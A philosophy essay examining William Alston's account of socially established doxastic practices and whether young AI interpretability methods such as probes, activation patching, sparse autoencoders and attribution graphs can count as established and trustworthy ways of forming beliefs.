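# Whether a young research field's methods count as socially established practices: Alston's requirement and AI interpretability

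## Alston's argument for trusting established practices, and the methods at issue

William Alston (1921–2009) was an American philosopher, for many years at Syracuse University, who wrote mainly on the theory of knowledge and the philosophy of religion. Much of his work deals with the old problem that people rely on perception, memory and reasoning for nearly everything they believe, yet nobody seems able to show that these are reliable without relying on them. In *Perceiving God* (1991), Alston proposed that we may rationally go on trusting such ways of forming beliefs, provided that they are socially established (roughly, shared, taught and in use for generations) and that nothing discredits them. He added that new ways of forming beliefs have to be proven before we trust them.

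Interpretability is a branch of AI research whose practitioners try to find out what a neural network represents and computes internally. It is needed because people design the training procedure but don't decide what the model will learn from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. An engineer can print out every number inside a trained model and still have little idea what the numbers mean. Researchers have therefore built methods that turn those numbers into statements such as "this model represents that the user is lying". Most of these methods are only a few years old, and specialists disagree about how far to trust several of them. Alston's argument is relevant because he asked what entitles anyone to rely on a way of forming beliefs before its reliability has been proved.

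### Why a good track record does not settle the matter

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, takes up a question from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid about whether it is rational to trust our basic sources of belief. A source is a habit of responding to a certain kind of input with a certain kind of belief. For example, when it looks to someone as if there is a tree ahead, she believes that there is one unless she has strong reasons to the contrary. A source is reliable if it would yield mostly true beliefs in the sorts of situations in which people normally use it, even if it would not do so in a world run by a deceiving demon.

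Pointing to past successes as evidence that sense perception is reliable means relying on sense perception to collect the evidence. Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and form the belief that there is a goldfinch outside. Before I can count this as a success, I have to find out whether your belief is correct, and the obvious way is to look for myself. Sending a third person would also rely on sense perception, and so would using a camera, because somebody has to look at the photographs. If another instrument reads the photographs, somebody has to read that instrument. Alston even imagines a science of ecology so advanced that one could infer the goldfinch's presence without seeing it, as astronomers once inferred the existence of Neptune. But that science would have been built on observations, and applying it to this window on this morning would require observed facts about the surroundings.

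Less direct arguments have the same problem. Perception lets us predict and control events, and independent observers mostly agree about what is in front of them. These facts seem to be excellent evidence that perception is reliable, but we learned them through perception, by looking to see whether the predictions came true and listening to what other observers reported.

Alston calls this *epistemic circularity*, and he is careful to separate it from the cruder fault of assuming one's conclusion as a premise, which he calls logical circularity. Written out, the track-record argument runs:

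- At time t₁, S formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ is true.
- At time t₂, S formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ is true.
- (And so on, through a large and well-chosen sample, of which let us say 97 per cent turn out true.)
- Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The conclusion is not among the premises, and the inductive reasoning is in order. The circularity is in how the person giving the argument gets her premises. If someone kept challenging her right to assert p₁, she would eventually have to appeal to the reliability of her senses. She accepts the conclusion "in practice" before she argues for it, even if she has never put it into words. This is a fact about human beings rather than about the argument's logic, since a creature that could learn about goldfinches without using senses could assert the same premises without circularity.

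Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise cogent argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that same source. "Otherwise cogent" means good apart from the circularity. He thinks it plausible that sense perception, memory, introspection, and deductive and inductive reasoning are all basic, though he does not claim to have proved it. Being basic does not make a source better, and many sources are not basic. A thermometer is not, since one can test it against melting ice and boiling water without trusting any thermometer. But the person running the test relies on her eyes, so the support for a non-basic source generally leads back, after a few steps, to a basic one.

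In 1986 Alston argued that the circularity does less damage than one would think. Suppose that a perceptual belief is justified whenever a person bases it on how things appear to her and has no overriding reason against it. Then she can be justified in believing the premises of the track-record argument without first being justified in believing that perception is reliable, and those premises can justify the conclusion. The argument will never persuade someone who doubts perception in practice as well as in theory, but it can take a person from merely relying on perception to an explicit and justified belief that perception is reliable. She can never have what Alston calls full reflective justification, which would require her to show that every premise she uses is justified, and every premise used in showing that, until no question is left.

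This answer justifies too many beliefs. Segars (2002), in a doctoral dissertation on Alston's epistemology, imagines a woman named Susan who reads in her horoscope that a colleague will propose to her today, and believes it. Suppose that the columnist is fairly reliable, though nobody knows this, and that Susan has tacitly trusted her for years. Any track record Susan could offer might be circular, but the 1986 paper's standard allows that, so her belief seems to count as justified. Most people would say that it isn't. According to Segars, Alston raised a similar case about a fortune-teller in *Perceiving God* and found the result unacceptable. The 1986 paper concludes only that circularity does no harm *if* the source is reliable, and a defender of crystal balls can say the same about them. Alston needed a way to separate perception from fortune-telling that did not depend on a non-circular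 proof of reliability, because by his own account no such proof is available even for perception.

### From sources to practices

Alston's solution was to assess the shared practices to which sources of belief belong, instead of assessing each source separately as a mechanism in one person's head. In *Precis of Perceiving God*, his summary of the book, Alston (1994) describes a *doxastic practice* (from the Greek for belief) as a way of forming beliefs and epistemically evaluating them. Relying on sense perception is one such practice, or a family of them, and so are relying on memory, introspection and the various kinds of reasoning.

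A practice includes ways of evaluating beliefs as well as forming them, so someone who forms perceptual beliefs also knows, more or less, when to distrust them. The look of a goldfinch gives a person *prima facie* justification for believing that a goldfinch is there, meaning justification that holds unless something overrides it. Alston distinguishes two ways of overriding it. The person may learn that the belief is false, for example because her neighbour picks up the bird and it is a painted decoy. Or she may learn that her experience does not indicate what it normally would, for example because somebody has stuck yellow film on the window. In that case there may still be a goldfinch, but what she sees is no longer a reason to think so.

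People mostly learn such checks from each other. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion who argued with Alston about this theory for years, explains in *Doxastic Practices* that a child has to learn from her parents and others what she is perceiving when she perceives a tree, a house or a star. What she learns from others also enters into the tests people use to tell real perceptions from apparent ones. Plantinga thinks teaching plays perhaps the largest part in perception and the smallest in elementary arithmetic and logic. A doxastic practice, then, is a learned and shared way of forming and correcting beliefs from a certain kind of input. On this view, Susan's trust in her columnist is not justified by being her own habit, even if the habit is long-standing.

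### The practical argument

Alston argues that a practice's being established counts in its favour because we could not show any alternative to be better. We cannot show, without circularity, that any of our basic practices is reliable, and the same would be true of any practice we adopted in its place. Giving up an established practice for another would therefore take enormous trouble and, as far as anyone could tell, leave us no better off. Mullen (2005), in *Practical Rationality and Idiosyncratic Beliefs*, restates the argument, including the reply to a sceptic who recommends having no beliefs. The reply is that this is not a serious possibility, because people form beliefs in daily life whether they want to or not.

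Alston calls the standing that a practice gets in this way *practical rationality*. Mullen quotes his explanation that a practice is practically rational when there is "no rational alternative" to it. Alston chose the word "practical" to distinguish this from the rationality a practice would have if someone produced sufficient reasons for thinking it reliable. It does not matter for his purpose that we have little control over most of our beliefs, because he claims that it would be rational to keep the practices we have if we did have a choice.

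In *Reply to Critics*, Alston (1995) uses an argument of Reid's against the suggestion that we can accept this for reasoning but not for perception because reasoning is more respectable. Reid argues that it is arbitrary to take deductive inference for granted while demanding proof that sense perception is reliable, because inference could not be proved reliable either.

Plantinga and Alston disagree about how many arguments Alston has here. Plantinga, in *The Argument for Practical Rationality*, counts two connected ones. The first rests on four considerations: our practices do not produce massive inconsistencies, we have no reason to think them unreliable, no alternative is demonstrably reliable, and switching would be hugely disruptive. The second rests on the principle that any socially and psychologically established practice has a presumption in its favour. Alston replied that he saw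 only one argument, that we have no rational alternative to the undefeated practices to which we are firmly committed, both socially and psychologically. The dispute matters more for a new practice than for an old one. If the argument depends mainly on how hard a practice is to give up, it gives little support to a method that its users could drop next week without much inconvenience, however many people use it.

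So far the conclusion is only that it is rational to *engage* in established practices. Alston also argued that it is rational to regard them as reliable, because engaging in a practice commits a person to its reliability. Someone who forms beliefs by looking, and accepts those beliefs as true, cannot reasonably refuse to admit, if asked, that looking is a reliable way of finding things out. Showing that it is practically rational to engage in a practice therefore also shows that it is practically rational to take it to be reliable.

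This is the weakest step in the argument. Turri (2008), in *Practical and Epistemic Justification in Alston's Perceiving God*, points out that Alston conceded that the practical rationality of a practice does not entail its reliability, and is not even evidence for it. The link is supposed to resemble the one that makes it absurd to say "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Turri denies the resemblance, arguing that an outsider can say without absurdity that certain people have overwhelming practical reasons to follow a practice and that the practice is probably unreliable. Even a participant need not call the practice reliable. Turri imagines a practice whose rules tell its members to believe in accordance with the evidence, and also tell them that they have no evidence on whether doing so leads to truth. A member who therefore declines to call the practice reliable is following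 the rules correctly.

Turri seems right that nothing here shows the beliefs of an established practice to be likely true. He quotes and rejects Alston's reply that, if no better kind of support is available, it is still relevant to know that these are, so far as we can judge, the most reasonable procedures to use in trying to believe truths and avoid falsehoods. Even if that is so, it shows only that we may rely on a practice, and someone who needs to know whether a particular belief is true may reasonably want more.

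Alston also came to doubt the argument, though for a different reason. By 1995 he described himself as "disposed to ditch the practical rationality approach". He had wanted a neutral standpoint from which to assess all practices at once, but he now saw that anyone arguing that perception is socially established has already used perception to find this out. He replaced the argument with the simpler view that we cannot appeal to anything beyond the practices to which we find ourselves firmly committed. We can only revise them from within and, in extreme cases, abandon one to keep the rest coherent. The 1991 version is still the one that matters for judging a new practice, because it includes an explicit social requirement.

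Its conclusion comes in two stages. It is prima facie rational to engage in a socially established doxastic practice, and to regard it as reliable. It is rational without qualification if, in addition, nobody has shown the practice to be unreliable or otherwise deficient in a way that cancels its initial standing. Along the way Alston brings in several further conditions:

- **An overrider system:** the practice includes background beliefs and checks by which its participants can reject some of its outputs.
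- **A degree of self-support:** relying on the practice brings successes of the kind one would expect if it were reliable, as perception brings prediction and control.
- **No massive internal contradiction:** its outputs do not conflict with one another so often as to overwhelm the enterprise.
- **No massive external contradiction:** its outputs do not conflict pervasively with those of a more firmly established practice.

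Self-support's place on this list is slightly uncertain. Alston says in his own summary that it can strengthen a practice's claims, which suggests that it is optional, while Turri's reconstruction includes it among the requirements for unqualified standing. The support is circular in either case, since we have to look to find out whether our predictions succeeded.

Alston developed this framework to defend the practice of forming beliefs about God from experiences in which God seems to be present. The framework can be judged apart from that use, and Adams (1994), in *Religious Disagreements and Doxastic Practices*, called it the best general framework for epistemology he had seen.

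### Four ways of reading a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens pass through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an *activation*, for every token. The model uses the last activation to compute a probability for each possible next token, and it generates its reply by choosing one token at a time. An interpretability method is a procedure for drawing conclusions about what the model represents or computes from these activations or the computations that connect them.

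In a hypothetical case, a customer tells a shop's chat assistant that her parcel never arrived and asks for a refund. The courier's record, included earlier in the conversation, shows that the parcel was delivered and that she signed for it in person. The assistant replies that it cannot offer a refund at this point and suggests that she look around the house. A researcher with access to the model wants to know whether it represents that the user is lying. This could mean only that information about the lie is present somewhere in the activations, or that the model also uses this information in composing its reply. It could even mean that the model distinguishes lying from honest error, which would be much more impressive. The methods bear on these readings to different degrees.

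A *probe* is the simplest of the four. The researcher collects some thousands of conversations and labels each according to whether the user in it is lying. She runs the model on all of them and records one activation from each, usually from a fixed layer and a fixed place, such as the last token of the user's message. On these activations she trains a small classifier, often of the form

p = σ(w · h + b),

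where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p comes out close to 1 for the liars and close to 0 for the honest users. The language model itself stays as it was. If the classifier also does well on conversations held back from training, the researcher applies it to the case of the missing parcel. It returns, let us say, 0.94, and she forms the belief that the model represents that the user is lying.

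The score most directly supports the claim that a simple rule can recover her labels from the activations. Perhaps the liars in her collection also complained more angrily, or their conversations more often contained an official record, and the rule detects one of those differences. Even if it does detect lying, the model may not use that information. Barez and colleagues observe that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in model activations, and they warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

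*Activation patching* was designed to test whether a model uses the information in its activations. The researcher prepares two conversations that differ in one respect and have the same number of tokens, so that their token positions correspond. In one, the courier's record shows that the parcel was delivered and signed for, so the customer is lying, and the model declines the refund. In the other, the record shows that the parcel was lost at the depot, so the customer is telling the truth, and the model grants the refund. The researcher runs the model on the conversation with the lie and stores the activations. She then runs it on the honest conversation, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the stored one and lets the model continue.

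To see what difference this makes she needs a measure, m, of how strongly the model leans towards declining, for example the log-probability of the first word of a refusal minus that of the first word of a consent. The effect of the patch is then

(m_patched − m_honest) / (m_lie − m_honest),

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it alone is enough to turn the honest case fully into the other. She repeats this for many layers and positions. If the effect is large at, say, layer 18 at the end of the customer's complaint, she forms the belief that the model represents at that point that the user is lying, and that its reply depends on this.

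Patching has an advantage over the probe because the researcher intervenes to reach a belief about causes. But a patch transplants the whole activation, including everything in it that differs between the two runs. The difference that mattered might be "this customer is lying" or just as easily "this parcel was signed for". A model could decline a refund because the parcel was signed for, without representing anything about the customer's honesty. A researcher who has thought of this alternative can choose conversations that separate the two.

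With probes and patching the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is meant to find the model's own categories. It takes in a very large number of activations recorded while the model reads ordinary text, with no labels attached. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large stock:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

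The first step turns the activation into a much longer list f, in which ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activation from that list. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ, with a limit on the length of the directions. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises nonzero entries in proportion to their size, with λ setting the strength of the penalty. As a result, most entries are zero for any given token. Each entry, together with its direction in W_dec, is called a feature. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features this way from models with billions of parameters.

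A feature has a number but no name. To name it, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short description that seems to fit them. Suppose one feature is most active on passages about insurance fraud, invented alibis and pupils who falsely claim that a dog ate their homework, and its label is "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage". The researcher finds this feature active at the end of the customer's complaint and concludes that the model represents that the user is lying. Her conclusion depends both on the feature being active, which is a matter of arithmetic, and on the label being right, which is a generalisation from a few dozen examples. The label "someone's story conflicts with a document" might have fitted those examples just as well.

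Researchers use an *attribution graph* for a more ambitious purpose, to trace how the model got from a particular conversation to a particular reply. They first train sparse networks, related to SAEs, to imitate certain parts of the original model's layers, so that labelled features stand in for computations that nobody could read directly. Substituting these networks for the parts they imitate produces a second model, called the *replacement model*. Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add correction terms that make the replacement model's output match the original's on that one conversation. They also hold fixed the pattern by which the model moves information from one token to another, so that a computer can calculate the direct influence of one active feature on a later one as a simple product. The graph's nodes are the tokens, the active features, the correction terms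 and the possible next words, and its arrows are the influences between them. There are far too many arrows to read, so software removes the weak ones, and the researcher groups features with similar labels.

In the parcel case, she might end up with a diagram in which "signed for on delivery" and "claims non-receipt" both feed into "speaker is being untruthful", which raises the probability of a refusal. She comes to believe that representing the user as lying was an intermediate step towards the model's answer. This is the most detailed of the four beliefs and rests on the most assumptions. The labels are uncertain, and the diagram directly describes only the replacement model. It describes the original only to the extent that the two models reach the same answer by the same route, which matching outputs cannot guarantee. Researchers often test such a diagram by suppressing one of its features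 in the original model and checking whether the reply changes as the diagram implies.

In practice, researchers tend not to separate these steps. A researcher who has worked with probes for a year sees an output of 0.94 and believes that the model has detected the lie, much as someone at the kitchen window sees a flash of yellow and believes that there is a goldfinch. If a colleague doubts her, they can train another probe, try patching, or look for a feature, but they cannot examine the representation without using some method. Whether this makes interpretability a basic source in Alston's sense depends on where one draws the boundaries of the practice. But the researcher's position is close enough to that of the person at the window to raise the question of whether we may trust beliefs like hers on the ground that Alston gives for trusting perception.

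## What "socially established" requires, and why

Alston's descriptions of established practices combine four features. Many people share the practice, they learn it from one another, it has lasted for generations, and its users have absorbed it so thoroughly that they could hardly stop using it. Sense perception more or less has all four, so anyone who takes it as the model can treat "socially established" as a single property. A method that researchers invented five years ago may have only one or two of these features. To judge whether Alston's reasons for trusting established practices apply to such a method, we have to work out which features each reason depends on.

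### Four components

In a passage of *Perceiving God* that Mullen quotes, Alston writes of practices that persist over "large segments of the population", but he does not require near-universality. In his summary of the book, he argues that we have no reason, in advance, to think a practice everyone shares is more likely to be reliable than one only some people take up. His example is theoretical science, which relatively few people practise and which he considers reasonably reliable. Adams makes a similar point about philosophy, which only a minority of any population ever learns, though it is established in recognisable intellectual communities. Alston contrasts socially established practices with "idiosyncratic" ones, which belong to one person or a handful. Most research fields fall somewhere between a handful of people and a large segment of the population.

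People who share a practice must also share its ways of checking beliefs. Alston found that different religions test reports of experiencing God against very different bodies of doctrine. He concluded that their members were engaged in different practices, even though all of them formed beliefs from what they took to be experience of the divine. By the same standard, a thousand researchers who all train probes might not share one practice if they disagree about what would show a probe's output to be mistaken.

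The second component is teaching. In *Religious Diversity and Perceptual Knowledge of God* (1988), Alston writes that practices are "socially established by socially monitored learning". Other people show the learner how to form beliefs of a certain kind and tell her when she gets one wrong. If a child reports an elephant in the garden, her parents tell her there could not have been one, and next time she may be slower to trust a large grey shape at dusk. Alston leaves open how much of this is innate. Adams thinks children acquire parts of sense perception before they begin to learn a language, and that much of it is probably inborn, so even perception meets this component only in part.

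Other people can correct a learner's reports without checking them against the facts. Alston's checks for the Christian practice of perceiving God include whether a report fits established doctrine and whether the person's life afterwards shows spiritual development. A novice whose elders correct her by these standards is learning a socially monitored practice, whether or not the doctrine is true. A practice can therefore meet the requirement of teaching even if its learners acquire only the ability to agree with their teachers.

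The third component is duration. Alston's phrase is "over a number of generations", and it is not obvious what he means by a generation. If he means generations of families, a practice needs most of a century. If he means generations of teachers and pupils, a research field could have several in thirty years, because a doctoral student may be supervising her own students within ten. A practice may also change while it lasts. In the 1988 paper, Alston says that religious practices have repeatedly run into inconsistencies and been able to adjust without losing their distinctive character.

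Finally, the practice has to be what Alston calls "firmly embedded in our psyches", a phrase Adams picks out. People typically take up a practice well before they are aware of it, and by the time they are old enough to reflect on it, they cannot help engaging in it. Plantinga illustrates this in *Practical Rationality Initially Characterized*. If somebody offered him a million dollars to believe that he lives in Wyoming, he could not make himself believe it, however hard he tried.

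Adams ranks practices by how deeply they are embedded. Perception and memory belong to what he calls the substructure of our thought. Judging other people's states of mind comes higher, since we learn it later and it varies more between cultures. Ethics and religion are higher still, followed by the academic disciplines, with philosophy perhaps "way up the mast in the crow's nest". Interpretability would also be a long way up, since people take it up as adults and mostly as a job.

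Adams thinks that Alston puts too much weight on the social components and too little on this individual one. A person can form beliefs only by using her own abilities and inclinations, so she has the same kind of practical reason to rely on herself as on the practices of her society. Adams would therefore ask whether a practice is firmly embedded in the individual, and whether its results feel right and seem plausible to her. In *Reply to Commentators*, Alston (1994) answers that the individual and the social do not compete, since people form beliefs as they do only because they have internalised a socially established practice. He also points out that what feels right is too often false.

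Alston's answer is plausible for perception and for philosophy, but it does not show that wide use and deep embedding always go together. A gambler may have a private way of reading roulette wheels so ingrained that he cannot watch one without expecting a result. Millions of people read thermometers, yet most of them could stop tomorrow if offered a better instrument. Alston argues both from how embedded a practice is and from how many people share it, and the first argument favours the gambler's practice while the second favours thermometer reading.

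### The argument from having no alternative

Alston's main argument is that we have no rational alternative to our established practices. In the 1988 paper, he puts this more starkly, as a choice between accepting all our basic practices and accepting none. If we allow circular arguments, we can easily give any practice a perfect track record by using each of its outputs both as the belief to be tested and as the test. If we don't allow them, we can't show that any basic practice is reliable. Either way, accepting some and rejecting others would be arbitrary. Since rejecting them all is not a live option, we should accept every socially established basic practice until something disqualifies it.

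This argument applies only to basic practices. If we can check a practice independently, we can do that instead of taking it on trust. Alston makes this point about recognising vintages of wine by taste. He calls this a "partial" practice because we have other ways to learn the vintage, such as reading the label on the bottle.

The argument also requires the practice to be embedded, because giving up a practice is unrealistic only for someone who would find it very hard to stop. It does not seem to require that anyone else share the practice. Alston's conclusion includes the words "socially established", but nothing in the premises explains why. If a woman has had a habit since childhood and cannot shake it off, it is as hard for her to abandon as perception is for the rest of us, and if the habit is basic, she has no proven substitute for it either. Mullen supports this suspicion by rewriting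 the fuller version of the argument, found in *Perceiving God*, to cover every way of forming beliefs, shared or not. He imagines that people who have never had a belief refuted give the revised argument, and he finds it at least as convincing for them as the original is for us.

Other people may still matter indirectly. If a researcher's colleagues all rely on a method, she will find it awkward to drop, because she would have to keep explaining her choice and could no longer use most of their results. Alston may have had something like this in mind when he wrote in 1995 that we are firmly committed to our practices both "socially and psychologically". But then the number of users matters only because it makes the method harder to give up, not because it suggests that they are likely to be right.

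According to Mullen, Alston was willing to treat established practices as innocent until proven guilty, but remarked in a footnote that he was not at all tempted to treat individual beliefs the same way. He gave no argument for the distinction at that point. To defend a similar distinction between established and idiosyncratic practices, he needed a reason related to society.

### The argument from persistence

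Alston gives a reason when he considers the objection that his theory is "not permissive enough" because it gives idiosyncratic practices no initial standing. He replies that a practice that has lasted over a number of generations has earned a right to serious consideration. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that the practice would hardly have survived so widely unless it brought people "into effective touch with some aspect(s) of reality" and its results confirmed this. We have no such reason to presume in favour of an idiosyncratic practice. He concludes that it is more reasonable and more efficient to give initial credence only to established practices and to require new ones to prove themselves.

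Alston's next argument rests on a factual claim, that practices which do not work tend to die out. If this is true, the survival of a practice is some evidence that it works, and the evidence should be better the longer the practice has lasted and the more people have had the chance to find it useless. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on duration and numbers of users, which mattered little in the argument from having no alternative. That earlier argument would hold even if all our practices were unreliable, provided that we could not tell. Teaching adds to the evidence for a practice, because one that outlives its first users must have had new ones who thought it worth learning.

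Embedding, however, adds nothing to this argument and may weaken it. If people cannot stop using a practice, they will continue whether or not it serves them well, as long as it does not kill them, so its survival is poor evidence of its merits. People could have stopped using thermometers at any time, so their continued use is better evidence of merit.

Alston describes what he gives to established practices as "initial, ungrounded credence", although he has just offered a ground for it. Presumably he means that nobody has to produce evidence for the particular practice, because the general point about survival covers them all. His claim is also weak, since it concerns only "some aspect(s) of reality". Persistence would at best show that a practice tracks something, which need not be what its practitioners believe they are tracking. Imagine a fishing village whose people have judged the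 mood of the sea god for three hundred years by the colour of the evening sky, and have stayed in harbour when he was angry. They may well have been in effective touch with the weather, and this could be why the practice lasted, but their beliefs were about the god. The users of a probe that responds to angry complaints could be in the same position if the probe often picked out liars and they took it to detect the model's representation of lying.

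### Why social establishment should matter to someone who wants the truth

Plantinga asks what social establishment has to do with truth. He understands practical rationality as ordinary means-end rationality. A thirsty person acts rationally if she does what she believes will get her a drink. Normally that means turning on the tap, but if she believed the nearest water was in the Sonoran Desert, it would be rational to go for a walk there. For belief, Alston says the goal is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, and he asks what it would be rational for us to do if we could choose our practices.

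In *The Original Position*, whose title he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls, Plantinga imagines knowing that he could stop forming beliefs by perception, memory and reasoning, and perhaps take up some other way instead. If he thinks socially established practices are especially likely to yield true beliefs, he should choose them. But if reading Nietzsche has convinced him that the common herd is commonly wrong, the rational choice would be a practice that only a gifted few engage in. Someone who wants the truth should choose the practices she thinks will lead to it, which may or may not be the established ones. Plantinga suspects that most of us think established practices do lead to truth, and that Alston's principle about them simply builds this opinion in.

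Alston takes Plantinga's main point to be a dilemma about which beliefs we use to judge the choice. If they include the belief that perception is reliable, it is trivially rational to go on using perception, but if they don't, it is hard to see why anyone would expect perception to lead to the truth.

Alston replied in 1995 that he had never meant rationality to depend on whatever a person happens to believe. He takes rational action to be the outcome of sound reasoning from acceptable premises, so people who believe that their heads are made of glass (an example from Descartes) are not rational in his sense if they wear football helmets at all times. He had in mind a reasonably intelligent member of our society who has the usual beliefs, including the belief that the standard practices are generally reliable. She realises that she cannot show that they are reliable, and concludes that she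 may not use that belief, or anything that presupposes it, in deciding how to form beliefs. She keeps her established practices because, as far as she can tell, she would be no better placed if she replaced them with others.

The reply deals with the reader of Nietzsche, at least if disdain is his only reason. It also lets Alston avoid both halves of the dilemma, because the chooser has normal beliefs but does not use the ones that would make her answer trivial. But it does not explain why a practice should have to be *socially* established. Her choice rests on the earlier argument from having no alternative, which would apply equally to a practice she shared with nobody. She does not seem entitled to use the argument from persistence, either. To know that some practices have lasted for centuries and others have died out, she has to rely on memory, perception and what other people have told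 her, and she has agreed not to presuppose that these are reliable.

This restriction makes sense for someone assessing all her practices at once, but much less sense for someone who is assessing one new method and doesn't doubt her eyes or her memory. Alston allows in the same reply that it can be worthwhile to take some practices for granted while scrutinizing others, as long as nobody pretends that the procedure has absolute authority. A person deciding whether to trust probes is in this position. She may use anything she knows about the history of other methods, including whether long-lived methods have tended to be more accurate. A possible answer to Plantinga's question is then that establishment matters to someone who wants the truth to the extent that it is evidence of truth.

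Turri doubts that it is. He thinks it at least as plausible that established practices persist because they make people "feel good" as that they persist because they produce mostly true beliefs. People who cannot cope with the prospect of death may take up a religion because it promises everlasting life, and be much happier as a result. Many nineteenth-century slaveholders believed that black people were naturally fit for slavery, and Turri has no doubt that their financial interest kept the belief going. Such ways of thinking can be widespread, lasting and well taught for reasons unrelated to their accuracy.

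The objection damages Alston's two arguments in different ways. Alston conceded that the argument from having no alternative is not evidence of reliability. His concession does not extend to the argument from persistence, which treats the survival of a practice, rather than the rationality of engaging in it, as the evidence. Turri offers a rival explanation of that survival. It is quite good for the slaveholders, who made money from what they believed, but not very good for perception, since people regularly learn things through perception that they would rather not know.

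Alston later gave an example that helps Turri's case. In his reply to Adams, he conceded that philosophy cannot reasonably claim to be highly reliable, because philosophers disagree so persistently, but said it is still rational to keep making the best judgements we can on philosophical questions. This seems right, and it means that a practice can be firmly established and well worth engaging in even when nobody should be confident that its outputs are mostly true. Showing that it is rational to engage in interpretability may therefore not justify confidence that its findings are mostly true.

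### The components as a checklist

Alston gives no number of years and no number of users, so a practice can be more or less established, and it can do well on one component and badly on another. There are four things to ask about it:

- Is it shared? Many people outside the circle of its inventors should form beliefs in this way and accept the same checks on them. The argument from persistence needs this.
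- Is it taught? Newcomers should learn both the practice and its checks from experienced users, who correct them when they go wrong. This supports the argument from persistence indirectly, by explaining how the practice is handed on.
- Has it lasted? It should have survived for generations, with enough time for people to find out whether it is any use. The argument from persistence needs this as well.
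- Is it embedded? Its users should find it very hard to stop forming beliefs in this way. The argument from having no alternative needs this, and also needs the practice to be one that nobody can check independently.

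## What standing a new practice has before it is established

A three-year-old method cannot have lasted for generations, however quickly it has spread, but this does not make it any less accurate. In *Reply to Pasnau*, a response to the philosopher Robert Pasnau's criticism of *Perceiving God*, Alston (1993) insists that how anyone came to choose a practice has nothing to do with whether it is reliable. A new method might therefore be excellent from its first day, but its first users have to decide whether to believe its results before they know whether it is reliable.

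Suppose a small team published a technique three years ago for finding and labelling features, and a few hundred researchers now use it. One of them applies it to the shop assistant that refused a refund for the missing parcel. She finds that a feature labelled "someone tells a falsehood to gain an advantage" is active, and concludes that the model represents the customer as lying. Alston took three positions between 1982 and 1995 that bear on the standing of such a conclusion, and Mullen and Adams each proposed a change to his 1991 position.

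### No credit without proof

In *Perceiving God* (1991), Alston holds that a new practice has no standing until its technique has proved itself. His earlier paper, *Religious Experience and Religious Belief* (1982), is more generous. It distinguishes two standards for when a person may engage in a practice. Under the stronger standard, practices are "guilty until proved innocent", and she should refrain unless she has adequate reasons to think the practice reliable. Under the weaker one, she may go ahead unless she has sufficient reasons to think it unreliable. Alston assumed that sense perception meets only the weaker standard, and he argued that the Christian practice of forming beliefs about God meets it too. He did not restrict the weaker standard to established practices, so a three-year-old method would meet it as long as nobody had good evidence that it was unreliable. *Perceiving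 God* in effect applies the weaker standard to established practices and the stronger one to new ones.

The 1982 paper also contains an argument against treating newness as a fault. Perception lets us predict events, and all normal adults engage in it, but neither is true of the Christian practice. Alston replies that such features would give us reasons to think a practice reliable, but that lacking these reasons is different from having reasons to think it unreliable. The same seems true of long use. In his reply to Pasnau, Alston calls social establishment one indicator of reliability and by no means an infallible one. He also says that he made his remark about practices surviving because they put people in touch with reality only to explain what idiosyncratic practices lack. If so, the 1991 answer gives the researcher a reason to suspend judgement about her label, but no reason to expect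 it to be wrong.

It is less clear what would count as proof. Alston holds that nobody can show a basic practice to be reliable without circularity, so a new basic practice could never meet his demand for proof. It could gain standing only by lasting long enough to become established, and until then generations of users would form beliefs to which they were not entitled.

Interpretability methods are in a better position, because researchers can check at least some of their results by other means. They can suppress a feature and read the model's reply, or try the method on a model with a known fact built into it. They can also use a method without believing its results. The researcher in the parcel case can treat the label as a hypothesis and use it to choose her next experiment. She is not yet engaging in a doxastic practice, because she has formed no belief based on the label. A method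 can therefore build a record before anyone relies on it. On the 1991 view, she should do only this until the test results are in. If the method passed the tests, its standing would improve at once, while a few hundred more users would make little difference.

### A world in which nobody has ever been wrong

Mullen thinks Alston has misplaced the role of social establishment. He asks us to imagine a world, Epistopia, whose people are much like us except that none of their beliefs has ever been defeated. Nobody there has noticed a contradiction between two of her own beliefs or met anyone who disagreed with her. Epistopia's epistemologists know from logic that beliefs could conflict, and they have noticed that they can't show any of their ways of forming beliefs to be reliable. They have sorted most of these ways into types, but some beliefs fit none of the types, and occasionally an individual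 or a small group begins to form beliefs in a new way. Nobody has ever had a reason to reject those beliefs either.

An Epistopian philosopher then applies Alston's no-alternative argument to every way of forming beliefs. When someone suggests trusting the established ways and distrusting the rare ones, the philosopher replies that this would be arbitrary, because nobody has a reason to doubt any of them. Reid had said much the same about people who trust reasoning but demand proof of perception. Mullen finds the argument convincing and concludes that unestablished practices in Epistopia are as rational as established ones.

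He infers that people have prima facie practical rationality simply by forming a belief, and that social establishment preserves this standing but does not create it. Our world differs from Epistopia because we have had to separate reliable practices from unreliable ones, and have found that "the idiosyncratic practices are the first to go". For us, therefore, a lack of social establishment is a very powerful undercutting defeater. Like the yellow film on the window, it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

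This makes prima facie standing very easy to get. Mullen considers Sam, who believes God has told him to shoot all his co-workers, and accepts that Sam is prima facie practically rational just because he has formed the belief. Sam is not rational without qualification, since a moral check that should have stopped him has failed. But if Sam has prima facie standing, so does a researcher who names features at random and believes the names are right. We therefore learn almost nothing about a new interpretability method from the fact that it has prima facie standing.

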